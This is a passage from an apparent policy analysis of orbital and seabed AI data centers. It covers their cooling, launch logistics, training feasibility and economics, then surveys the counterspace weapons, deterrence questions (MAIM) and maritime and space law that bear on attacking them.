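The middle column is too hot for the chips, which Musk says are designed for about 97°C. The right-hand column works for the June design and barely works for the current average. If we make the same allowances as for the 1 MW satellite in the previous section, sunlight, heat from the Earth and a partly blocked view of space would raise the 80°C to about 111°C.

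SpaceX could solve this with a somewhat larger radiator. With those allowances included, radiating 175 kW at 97°C takes about 264 square meters of surface, or a double-sided panel of 132 square meters. That is only a fifth more than the stated area, so cooling doesn't look likely to stop Starmind, though the margins are thin. The 250 kW peak would have to be brief. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells accessories for Musk's products, says that batteries help supply the peak and that SpaceX sized the satellite for its average power draw.

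### Launching a gigawatt

A gigawatt of computing takes about 5,700 satellites of 175 kW each, with 411,000 chips in total. The satellites would weigh about 23,000 tons at 4 tons each, or 17,000 tons at the 3 tons each in SpaceX's letter.

SpaceX is developing the Starship rocket to launch them. It is supposed to carry at least 100 tons and land both of its stages for reuse. At 100 tons per flight, launching 23,000 tons would take about 230 flights. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, estimates 30 to 50 satellites per flight, which would mean 115 to 190 flights. But fifty 4-ton satellites would weigh 200 tons, twice what SpaceX has promised for the current version. Sun-synchronous orbits also take more fuel to reach than the low orbits for which companies usually quote a rocket's capacity.

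SpaceX set its annual record of 165 launches in 2025, all on Falcon 9 rockets, according to *Nvidia ra mắt siêu máy tính cho trung tâm dữ liệu* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. A Falcon 9 carries about 17 tons when it lands its booster, so launching a gigawatt of Starmind at the 2025 rate would take about eight years.

Starship was still making test flights in November 2026. On one recent flight the booster exploded, and a day later the launch tower's arms caught the returning upper stage, the Los Angeles Times reported. The catch was progress because full reuse depends on recovering the upper stage intact, though SpaceX had already learned to recover the booster. If a Starship carrying 25 satellites failed on the way up, SpaceX would lose about $114 million in servers at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, but less than half a percent of a gigawatt cluster.

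The FCC's deadlines require many more than 230 flights. The table assumes that each flight carries 25 satellites and that SpaceX begins each stage only after the previous deadline.

| Deadline | Satellites | Average computing power | Flights in this stage | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW | 4,000 | 5.5 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW | 16,000 | 15 |
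| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW | 20,000 | 27 |

An early start would spread the flights out, and SpaceX says on its website that production could begin in late 2027. But if the satellites last five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working, which would take 22 flights a day. Musk's goal is 30 Starship flights a day by 2030. No rocket has come close to that rate, but SpaceX has repeatedly done, late, things that others thought it would never do.

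Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, has forecast that SpaceX could have 5 GW in orbit by 2028. That would take about 29,000 satellites and more than 1,100 flights, and SpaceX would have to make nearly all of those flights within about 14 months of the first launches, which seems very unlikely. A gigawatt by the early 2030s is easier to believe, because it would take 230 flights, which is not many for a working reusable rocket.

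### Training on a ring around the Earth

In a letter to the FCC, SpaceX mentions sending "AI inference results" down to users, and it says on its website that the satellites will beam results back through Starlink. Nvidia markets Kyber Galaxy for "data center-class inference in space". Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who runs its data center business, told reporters that orbital data centers "will add inference capacity", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*. Orbital, a startup planning its own satellites, says that training does not suit them.

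One satellite is far too small for a frontier training run. If it got as much computing power per watt as a data center on land, its 175 kW would match about 230 H100s, which would need 35 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Rubin chips do more computation per watt, but even with a fivefold improvement the run would take seven years.

A training run would therefore have to link thousands of satellites. The densest sun-synchronous rings below 600 km have 4,999 satellites each, or about 875 MW, so a gigawatt cluster would need slightly more than one complete ring around the Earth. Neighboring satellites would be 8.7 km apart, well within the 300 km at which Google expects to reach 10 terabits a second, so the distance is not a problem in itself.

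The problem is the satellites' arrangement in a ring around the Earth. In a standard method for sharing results around a ring, each machine passes pieces of them to its neighbor until every machine has the total. Each satellite sends about twice the size of the full set of results, or four terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. This would take 320 seconds over a 100-gigabit Starlink laser and 3.2 seconds over one of Google's planned links. The data also has to travel around the Earth twice, which adds 0.3 seconds at the speed of light.

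Whether 3.5 seconds is tolerable depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. The gigawatt cluster that van Berkel modeled processes a million tokens in about three milliseconds. Even with a hundred times as many tokens per step, the satellites would compute for 0.3 seconds and then wait 3.5 seconds, leaving them idle more than 90% of the time. With Starlink's current lasers, they would be idle almost all the time.

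SpaceX could instead fly its satellites in a tight formation, as Google intends to, but the orbits it described to the FCC don't suggest that it plans to. Satellites 70 meters wide could also hardly fly 100 meters apart. Training methods that exchange results only occasionally would suit the ring better, if they work for frontier models.

Starmind could still do a large part of the work in a training run. Developers now spend much of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. The attempts are inference, so satellites could run them separately and send down only text. A cluster on land would use the text to update the model and send the new version up. A two-terabyte model would take under three minutes to send over one Starlink laser, and the satellites could pass the data along the ring as it arrived.

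That arrangement would leave the land cluster as the target. If an attacker destroyed it, Starmind's satellites could keep answering customers' questions with the last version of the model, but they could not improve it.

### Starcloud and the other constellations

Starcloud is the main company claiming that training belongs in space too. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in an Nvidia announcement that customers could run both training and inference there. Starcloud trained NanoGPT, a small teaching program, on the works of Shakespeare using its H100 in orbit. The tutorial version of that exercise takes a few minutes on one chip on the ground.

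The company's early business is analyzing images from other satellites. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of sending down a one-kilobyte answer instead of hundreds of gigabytes of raw data. The company's long-term plan is a 5 GW structure with solar and cooling panels about 4 km on each side. The size is roughly right, since 16 square km of panels would produce 4.3 GW at Google's figure of 270 watts per square meter. All the chips could sit close together and connect by cable, so this design would suit training much better than a ring of separate satellites. But the largest structure anyone has built in orbit, the International Space Station, is about 109 meters long and took more than a decade to assemble.

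Starcloud has since applied to the FCC for a constellation of up to 88,000 satellites, which looks like a more conventional first step. In March 2026, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, applied for up to 51,600 satellites in a project called Project Sunrise, which it plans to build over the coming years. A startup called Cowboy Space also plans to build satellites over the coming years. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, argued in filings on the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin applications that the FCC should not treat any of them as routine.

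China was the first to launch a group of satellites meant to compute together. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation, connected by lasers of up to 100 gigabits a second. Together they can do about 5 petaflops of AI work, roughly as much as five H100s. The planned 2,800 satellites would provide about 1,000 petaflops, or 1,000 H100s, half of HiCloud's target for its seabed modules off Hainan. The constellation's satellites mainly process their own observations of the Earth.

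China's main state-owned space contractor has announced a more ambitious goal of building gigawatt-class computing infrastructure in space as part of its plans for the next five years. It has not shown how it would launch that much hardware. When the contractor set the goal, China had no reusable rocket comparable to the Falcon 9 in regular service, so it would need far more rockets per gigawatt than SpaceX.

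### Whether it would pay

Musk says that space will be "the most economically compelling place to put compute". SpaceX's argument is mainly about speed, because power on land is getting harder to find and sunlight in orbit needs no grid connection. SpaceX is more cautious in its share prospectus, where it warns investors that orbital data centers are technically very complex (Wondrasek 2026, *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could win a large order from SpaceX, yet he said in an earnings call that "the economics are poor today" and would improve (TechRepublic, *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*).

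A gigawatt data center on land costs $38 billion, of which about $12 billion is for everything except servers and networks. Electricity for five years costs another $3 billion to $15 billion at the prices Google's researchers use. An orbital data center avoids both expenses, so SpaceX could spend $15 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt on launches and on building the satellites, apart from their computers, without exceeding the cost on land.

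| Launch price per kg | Cost to launch 1 GW (23,000 tons) | Left to build each satellite, without its computers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to $2,900 (now) | $34 billion to $66 billion | Nothing |
| $500 | $11 billion | $0.6 million to $2.7 million |
| $200 | $4.6 billion | $1.8 million to $3.9 million |

Johnston has said that Starcloud could compete with data centers on land if launch costs about $500 per kilogram. That would require the company to build a multi-ton satellite for the price of a large house, or its customers to face high electricity prices otherwise. Google's figure of $200 leaves more money for building the satellite. The budget also makes orbit look better than it should, because a building and a substation on land last much longer than five years, while the satellite's panels and radiators burn up with its chips.

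SpaceX has two advantages that the table leaves out. Its launches cost it less than the price it charges customers. Its data centers also wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection, and one that starts work a year or two earlier could earn enough to cover a good deal of extra expense.

Amazon told the FCC that the plan was a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", and that launching the full constellation could take centuries. At its 2025 pace, the Falcon 9 would indeed need about 1,400 years to launch a million 4-ton satellites. But Amazon is building a rival satellite network, and its objection assumes that Starship never works as intended, which is in dispute. FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied that Amazon should worry about its own launches.

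Lenders, who took Nvidia chips as collateral for a recent $43 billion loan package for SpaceX, have a more practical doubt because a bank cannot repossess a chip in orbit, the *Financial Times* reported on November 20.

A government that wanted protection might accept the extra cost, but it could not yet buy enough launches. All the rockets SpaceX flew in its record year would have put about 120 MW into orbit.

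## How satellites carrying data centers could be attacked

Several kinds of weapons could reach a cluster in orbit, though the drones that shut down Amazon's and Yandex's data centers could not. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack satellites. It groups the methods into missiles fired from the ground, weapons already in orbit, electronic warfare such as jamming, directed energy (lasers and microwaves) and cyberattack. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

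### Finding and following a satellite

Hiding a data center in orbit is close to impossible. The US military publishes the paths of most of the satellites it tracks, and Russia and China have their own radars and telescopes. SpaceX has told the FCC which orbits Starmind will use. Each satellite described in its May letter has 800 square meters of panels, radiator and body, with nothing in front of it to block radar.

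China has researched satellites that are hard to see, including an olive-shaped test craft that it presented in 2022, according to Defense Daily. A data center could not copy that shape, because it has to turn large panels toward the sun and give off more than a hundred kilowatts of heat as infrared light.

Maneuvering would protect a satellite a little. Clayton Swope said in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, that public tracking data is no longer good enough because satellites maneuver too much. A satellite 650 km up that speeds up by only half a meter per second climbs about 1 km, and a day later it trails its predicted position by about 140 km. But it stays on almost the same path around the Earth, whereas a ship can turn in any direction. A radar at the attacker's launch site would detect the satellite as it rose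 over the horizon, about seven minutes before it passed overhead.

The dawn-dusk orbit also makes the timing of the satellites' passes easy to predict. Google's formation would come within sight of any launch site around sunrise and sunset every day.

As on land, an attacker can't see which model the chips are working on. However, satellites flying 100 to 200 meters apart would strongly suggest training, since a model that fits on one satellite can answer requests without neighbors. An orbital cluster therefore has to rely on being expensive to reach, on having many satellites, or on its enemies choosing not to attack.

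### Missiles from the ground

Four countries have destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile in this century. The table gives approximate figures.

| Test | Height of the satellite | Trackable pieces | What happened to the debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most is still in orbit |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | Fewer than 200 | All fell within two years |
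| India, March 2019 | 280 km | More than 100 | All fell within about three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | 1,500 | Most has fallen |

The target's height matters more than anything else in the table because it largely determines how long the debris stays in orbit. Thin air slows debris in low orbits until it burns up, but at 860 km this takes decades or longer. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all the tests by these four countries, including Cold War tests, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit. China's 2007 target was a weather satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit, in the middle of the 686 to 1,002 km range where SpaceX wants to put most of Starmind.

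China has since turned the missile it tested in 2007 into an operational weapon against satellites in low Earth orbit, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). A missile of this kind would reach Google's formation in less than ten minutes. Altitude therefore protects a satellite from cheap weapons but not from a major power.

However, an SM-3, the type of missile that the US Navy used in 2008, costs more than $10 million. If Starmind cost the same as a data center on land, including five years of electricity, each of its satellites would be worth $7 million to $9 million. Destroying a gigawatt cluster of 5,700 satellites one at a time with SM-3s would cost the attacker at least $57 billion, more than the cluster itself, and no country is known to have anywhere near that many missiles. By contrast, a few drones shut down an entire Yandex site on the ground.

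### Weapons already in orbit

A satellite can also attack another satellite. Russia has put probable prototypes of such weapons into low Earth orbit five times since 2017, according to the U.S. Space Force, and the four most recent went into orbits that matched those of American national security satellites. In May 2026 Russia used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a Western company's radar satellite, which supplies images to Ukraine.

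China tested a weapon in low orbit in late October 2026, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on four unnamed people. One said the weapon was part of a system that attacks satellites with a missile or another projectile, and two said the test left no dangerous debris. A Pentagon official confirmed a test, while a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said the embassy wasn't aware of one. There is therefore very little public evidence of how well the weapon works.

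General Douglas Schiess, who leads the US Space Force, said in September that its members "operate on-orbit weapons", according to *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. He didn't say what kind, but Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* reports that experts think they are most likely jammers.

An orbiting weapon can attack a satellite using little fuel only if the two orbit in the same plane. Changing an orbit's plane by 10 degrees takes a velocity change of about 1.3 km per second, more than many satellites can achieve in their lifetime. Swope therefore treats a shared plane as the main warning sign, because most satellites have no ordinary reason to match another's plane.

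That warning would be less useful for data centers. All dawn-dusk orbits of the same height lie in nearly the same plane, and companies and governments already use them for radar imaging. An attacker could put a weapon there, call it an imaging satellite, and leave it near thousands of possible targets until it was needed.

### The argument from numbers

Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, thinks data centers would be safer in orbit than on the ground. He told Bloomberg that a large constellation spreads its work over so many satellites that losing a few would have little effect (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026, *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand*).

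A constellation that runs inference would be hard to disable with missiles. If an attacker destroyed 50 of the 5,700 satellites in a gigawatt of Starmind, the owner would lose less than 1% of that capacity, and the other satellites would keep answering requests. The attacker would have spent half a billion dollars or more.

Having many satellites would also help a training run withstand attacks if they were far apart. A gigawatt cluster in orbit would need software that copes with frequent failures anyway, and a missile strike would be another such failure. If a missile destroyed one satellite in a Starmind ring, the satellites on either side would be about 17 km apart, still well within range of their laser links.

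But a ring that long would be idle most of the time if it trained synchronously with constant exchanges. To train efficiently in this way, the satellites have to fly close together, and then one missile threatens many of them. NASA uses a simple formula to estimate how many pieces a violent collision produces:

N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

N is the number of pieces longer than L meters, and M is the mass of the colliding objects in kilograms. For a two-ton satellite, the formula gives about 79,000 pieces longer than 1 cm and about 1,500 longer than 10 cm, close to the number of that size that Russia's 2021 test produced.

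Suppose those pieces flew off evenly in all directions from one of the 81 satellites in Google's formation. A satellite with 100 kW for computing would need about 460 square meters of solar panels. If its panels faced the explosion, nearly 300 of the pieces would hit them from 100 meters away, and about three would hit them from 1 km away.

Real debris does not spread evenly. Many hits would only crack some solar cells, because small pieces leave a collision at hundreds of meters per second, while objects in crossing orbits collide at many kilometers per second. Still, a single strike would probably cripple the nearest satellites and might damage most of the formation. Many pieces would also cross the formation's path again on later orbits. Google could launch several formations, but each would train separately because the links between them would be slower than those within a formation.

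If DiLoCo and similar methods work for training frontier models, they would weaken this trade-off, because an owner could spread a cluster widely enough to make missiles a poor weapon against it.

### Weapons that can fire again

A large constellation can withstand missiles more easily than any other weapon. Ron Lerch, an intelligence adviser at the U.S. Space Force, agrees with Johnston that using a missile to remove one satellite out of a thousand costs too much. But a ground-based microwave weapon could fire repeatedly, he said in March 2026, according to SpaceNews' *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*. High-power microwaves damage electronics without breaking a satellite apart. Lerch pointed to a Chinese research paper that describes such a weapon.

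The satellites' orbits would carry them past the weapon. If it were at middle latitudes and could reach any satellite whose path came within 500 km, a ring of 5,000 Starmind satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit would be in range for about 45 minutes around dawn and again around dusk. Each satellite would come within range about once a day on average. If the weapon needed one minute per satellite, it could fire at about 90 a day and at the entire ring in less than two months. Several such weapons could do this during a single training run.

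Nobody has publicly shown that a microwave weapon on the ground can disable a satellite hundreds of kilometers away. The Polish startup Ares Shield is developing a much smaller microwave weapon for use against drones. It works at 100 meters, and the company hopes to reach 2 km. A military system would have far more power, but the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so the weapon Lerch warns about may be years away.

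China already has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt, degrade or damage satellites in low Earth orbit, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's 2026 report on space security, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026). The agency thinks China may put lasers or similar weapons in orbit by the late 2020s. Russia has a laser called Peresvet that can blind the sensors of satellites overhead.

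A laser can make a spy satellite useless by blinding its camera, but a data center satellite does not need to see the ground. An attacker would have to heat it enough to damage its panels or structure, which takes a much more powerful laser. The U.S. Space Force says China could have lasers that strong by the mid-to-late 2020s. Starmind's radiators might be a weak point, since they seem to have little spare capacity to shed heat.

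### Jamming and hacking

Jamming is the most common attack on satellites in today's wars. It would do little against the links between Starmind's satellites, because most are lasers, and an attacker would have to get into the narrow beam to interfere. The radio link to customers on the ground is easier to disrupt. In January 2026 Iran broadcast false GPS signals so that Starlink terminals there could not determine their location, which cut off many Iranians. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said on the CSIS panel that SpaceX found a fix fairly quickly.

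Jamming would stop inference for customers in the affected area but would hardly disturb a training run, which makes it unusual among the weapons covered here.

Hacking threatens both. Samson's colleague Kathleen Brett said on the same panel that researchers counted 161 space-related cyber incidents in the war between Russia and Ukraine from 2022 to 2025. Secure World Foundation also reports major breaches at the European Space Agency and says some communications satellites send data without encryption.

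A constellation's size does not protect it from hackers, because its satellites are nearly identical and get their software from the same company. In July 2025 an internal software failure, not an attack, took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours. Someone who broke into Starmind's update system could perhaps shut down all its satellites as easily as one. Data centers on land have the same weakness, but their owners can send technicians to restart or replace the machines, whereas a satellite that stops accepting commands is usually lost.

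### A nuclear explosion in orbit

Having many satellites would give almost no protection against a nuclear weapon. On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 km away. It also released huge numbers of fast electrons, many of which were trapped by the Earth's magnetic field in belts around the planet. Satellites passed through these belts on every orbit, and at least six failed in the following months as the radiation damaged their solar cells or electronics. One was Telstar 1, an early communications satellite launched the day after the test. Aviation Week's opinion article *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* argues that today's large constellations could be disabled in the same way.

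A 2001 study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that a single nuclear explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could within weeks to months disable every satellite in low Earth orbit that was not specially hardened.

If an explosion made the radiation inside a chip's shielding 100 times as strong as normal, the chip would take about seven weeks to reach the dose at which its memory became unreliable in Google's proton test. The factor of 100 is an assumption, since the real figure would depend on the bomb, the height of the explosion and the orbit. The solar panels would have much less protection. A nearly complete training run could still finish, but a new one could not start until the radiation had faded or the owner had launched hardened satellites.

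American officials have warned since 2024 that Russia is developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency reports that the weapon could cause the sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). In November, German media reported, citing Western intelligence, that Russia was preparing to launch a device called Sputnik-S, which had been stored near Moscow for several years. Russia has not commented. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can verify these claims, but the physics of such a weapon is well established.

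### Launch pads, ground stations and factories

A constellation may be easier to attack through its facilities on the ground. U.S. Space Force doctrine includes strikes on ground targets among its ways of fighting for control of space, according to STL.News' *U.S. Confirms Weapons Are Now Deployed in Space* (2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, American officials said they had bombed Iran's space command. Samson said she still did not know what that meant and wondered whether the target was a launch site.

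Ground stations and customers' terminals are the most exposed parts of a satellite network. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat's network and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe without harming the satellite. Starlink has more than a hundred ground stations in the United States alone, and its satellites can pass data to one another by laser and send it down elsewhere, so an attacker would have to hit many ground stations.

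Launch sites are much scarcer. SpaceX has built Starship pads in southern Texas and on Florida's Space Coast, and launching a gigawatt of Starmind would take about 230 flights from them. An attacker who wanted to prevent an orbital cluster could hit a few pads during the months or years of launches, much as they could bomb a data center on land during construction.

Once the cluster is in orbit, destroying the launch pads would weaken it slowly. If the satellites last five years, a gigawatt cluster would need about 1,140 replacements a year, or 46 flights. Without replacements, it would shrink by about 20% a year, but by only 3% during a two-month training run. A strike on the satellite factory would have a similar effect, possibly a longer one, because a company can repair a launch pad faster than a specialized factory.

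These ground sites are as easy to find as any data center, and attacking one in Texas or Florida is as difficult as attacking a data center in Tennessee. Once operating, an orbital cluster depends less on its ground sites than HiCloud's undersea modules depend on their shore station, because it makes its own power and an attacker cannot turn it off by cutting a cable.

### Defenses on board

Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company that stores data in space, announced in August 2026 that it would pay Ares Shield up to $6 million for modules to protect its satellites. Each module would use sensors and software to recognize an approaching satellite, then warn it off or disable it with microwaves, which leave no debris. Ares Shield plans to deliver the first modules, for three satellites, in 2028 or 2029.

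At up to $2 million per satellite, the same protection would cost as much as $11 billion for a gigawatt of Starmind, though a large order would surely be cheaper, and up to $160 million for an 81-satellite formation. Tight formations are easier to defend in one respect, because a few guards can cover all the satellites in them. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their spacecraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*.

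A module like this might stop a satellite that approaches over several hours. It would do little against a ground-launched missile, which meets its target at more than 7 km per second and would cross 2 km in under a third of a second.

Dodging a missile would not work either. The electric thrusters that Starlink satellites use to save fuel push with about 0.17 newtons, less than the weight of a golf ball. In the seven minutes between a missile's launch and its arrival, one thruster could move a two-ton satellite about 7 meters, much less than the satellite's width. Stronger chemical engines could move it kilometers, but the missile can steer too, and the whole formation would have to move together to keep its links.

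In June 2026 the American company Rocket Lab launched a spacecraft for the Space Force within 17 hours of getting the order. A country could use launches like that to send guard satellites toward a suspicious spacecraft. Replacing a lost formation of data center satellites would take far longer, since its owner would need spares in storage and several large rockets ready to fly.

### Why attackers have held back, and who might not

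Secure World Foundation found that countries have used only non-destructive methods against satellites in active conflicts. Samson thinks debris is one reason, since a country that wants to keep using space, such as China, would be polluting an environment it depends on.

China's stake in orbit is growing quickly. It launched 384 satellites in 2025, up from 40 in 2016, according to The Vanguard USA, and is building two constellations to compete with Starlink. So the argument probably holds for China, and should get stronger if China builds data centers in orbit too.

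Swope said he worries about Russia more than China because Russia has less invested in space and might be willing to "wreck space for everyone". Russia made only 17 launches in 2025 and increasingly relies on other countries' satellites for images. SpaceX alone operates about two-thirds of the 16,920 active satellites, so debris or radiation in low orbit would hurt the United States much more than Russia. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test is also a reason not to rely on its caution, because the debris endangered the International Space Station while Russian cosmonauts were on board.

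Fear of debris would also discourage an attack least below 600 km, where SpaceX's plans are otherwise safest. Much of the debris there would fall fairly soon, as SpaceX's dead satellites would, so the attacker would lose less. Higher up, debris would last for decades, which would discourage an attack more but do the constellation more lasting harm if one happened anyway.

Lasers, microwaves and hacking can disable a satellite without breaking it up into debris, and China's October test reportedly left no dangerous debris. *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight* says that space favors the attacker and rewards whoever strikes first, which makes restraint less reliable once a crisis begins.

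A data center could also be a more tempting target than most satellites. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks launches and debris, told Bloomberg that orbital data centers would become "very much military targets" if a military used them to help aim its missile defenses. Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space warfare at Durham University, said more generally that putting anything valuable in orbit gives attackers more to gain from striking there.

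A state with almost nothing in orbit would lose the least by attacking satellites. Iran has about 14 satellites and has already struck American data centers on land, but it has never shown that it can hit a satellite with a missile. North Korea has nuclear warheads and has fired missiles more than 6,000 km up, ten times the height of Google's planned formation. It would not need to hit a satellite directly, because a nuclear explosion in low orbit does not have to be accurate.

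## Whether distance makes an attack easier or harder to order

Moving a cluster out to sea or into orbit could make it harder to reach but make a strike on it politically easier to order. A leader who orders a strike has to accept the consequences. A missile that hit a data center in Tennessee would strike American soil and could kill the people working there, while one that hit a satellite would do neither.

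### Why MAIM's authors want remote sites

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers far from cities to keep civilians out of danger if a rival attacks. They borrow the idea from nuclear strategy, in which the superpowers placed missile silos and command posts away from population centers. They do not intend the distance to protect the data centers, which must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

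Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends remote sites in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, because sabotage there would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. He recommends them only to readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. To readers who prefer the race, he suggests hardened data centers, training spread over many sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation. An owner who chooses a remote site for protection may therefore make an attack easier to order.

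By this reasoning, a sealed vessel on the seabed or a satellite is close to an ideal MAIM site, because nobody is on board. An attack on one would also be less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war. To hit Tennessee from its own territory, China would have to fire long-range missiles toward the American interior, and the United States could not be sure whether they carried nuclear warheads while they were in flight.

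### What a strike without casualties costs

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American plane nearby. President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia, bombed its bases within days, and then killed Qasem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general.

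The two cases differ in other ways. For example, the American embassy in Baghdad was attacked shortly before Soleimani's death. They still suggest that destroying an expensive unmanned machine can provoke a weaker response than killing one person. But a gigawatt cluster costs hundreds of times as much as a Global Hawk, so its owner's government would be under much more pressure to respond.

Moving a data center from remote land to the sea may not save many more lives. Data centers employ few people for their size, and an attacker can choose to strike when fewer of them are there. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor on a Sunday in 1981, when it expected the foreign workers to be away, though the raid still killed eleven people.

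A strike on a crewed ship would be politically harder to order. During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was too small to stop a Soviet attack, partly because killing its soldiers would have drawn America into the war. A data ship's technicians could deter an attack in the same way, but the owner would be using them as hostages. Seabed vessels and satellites have no crew to provide this protection.

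### Deniable attacks

Delaney lists the actions China might take against an American AI project, from least to most severe. They are cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage (such as paying local criminals to cut fiber cables or damage a grid connection), assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear attacks. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

Untraceable sabotage is particularly easy against a seabed cluster, as the Nord Stream explosions and the broken Baltic cables suggest. The law can also protect the ship responsible. A Helsinki court dismissed the case over the *Eagle S*, a tanker flying the flag of the Cook Islands, after treating the broken cable as an incident of navigation outside Finland's territorial waters. Under the law of the sea, only the ship's flag state or the crew members' own countries may prosecute such an incident.

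How easily an attacker could deny attacking an orbital data center depends on the weapon. Satellites that watch for missile launches would detect an anti-satellite missile, and only four countries have shown that they can destroy a satellite with one. If a satellite stopped working after a hack or a burst of microwaves, its owner might blame a faulty part. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends crisis channels between governments, cloud companies and satellite operators so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

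An attacker who could not disable an orbital cluster by hacking might have to go straight to an open attack, at least until microwave weapons work over hundreds of kilometers. Against a seabed cluster, the attacker could instead send a ship to drag its anchor.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, partly because attacks are hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur. That is plausible for an owner deciding whether to build, but untraceable sabotage works less well as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. An owner who thinks an anchor accidentally broke its cable will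 repair it and carry on. The owner may also mistake a real accident for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

### Whose territory, ship or satellite

The UN Charter does not limit self-defense to attacks on land. Article 2(4) bans the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". For a remote cluster, the question is whether an attack on it counts as an attack on a state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Outer Space Treaty partly answer this by assigning each location to a state. The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.

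| Location of the cluster | State with jurisdiction | Is it that state's territory? |
|---|---|---|
| River, port, or seabed within 22 km of the coast | Coastal state | Yes |
| Fixed installation 22 to 370 km from the coast | Coastal state | No |
| Ship on the high seas | State whose flag it flies | No |
| Satellite | State that registered it | No |

Most underwater and floating data centers that exist or are under construction lie within a country's territory. Bombing HiCloud's Shanghai site, which is 10 km from the coast, would be an attack on China itself, and bombing the barge in Stockton or Samsung's planned berths in Texas would be an attack on the United States.

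Farther out, Article 56 of the Convention, as reproduced by La'o Hamutuk, a research group in Timor-Leste, gives the coastal state jurisdiction over installations in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 370 km from the coast. Article 80 applies the same rules to installations on the continental shelf, according to the text on InforMEA, a UN treaty portal. But an installation has no territorial sea of its own, according to a paper published by the Nippon Foundation. The coastal state can declare a safety zone of only 500 meters around it, so a foreign survey ship may lawfully pass a kilometer from a seabed cluster. Article 79 also entitles every state to lay cables on the shelf, which a hostile cable ship could use as a pretext for working nearby.

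Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, reproduced by the Philippine maritime institute IMOA, a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. In peacetime, other countries' navies can board it only in exceptional cases such as piracy. Many shipowners register in Panama or Liberia to save money, but this could be a mistake for the owner of a data ship. In a 2003 ruling on attacks on shipping during the Iran–Iraq war, the International Court of Justice said that an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship, because it did not fly the American flag.

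In 1987 Kuwait put 11 of its tankers under the American flag to gain protection, and the US Navy escorted them. A missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, that October, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice later found that the United States had not proved Iran fired the missile, so it could not justify the response as self-defense. A government would have the same difficulty justifying retaliation if it could not trace an attack on its data ship.

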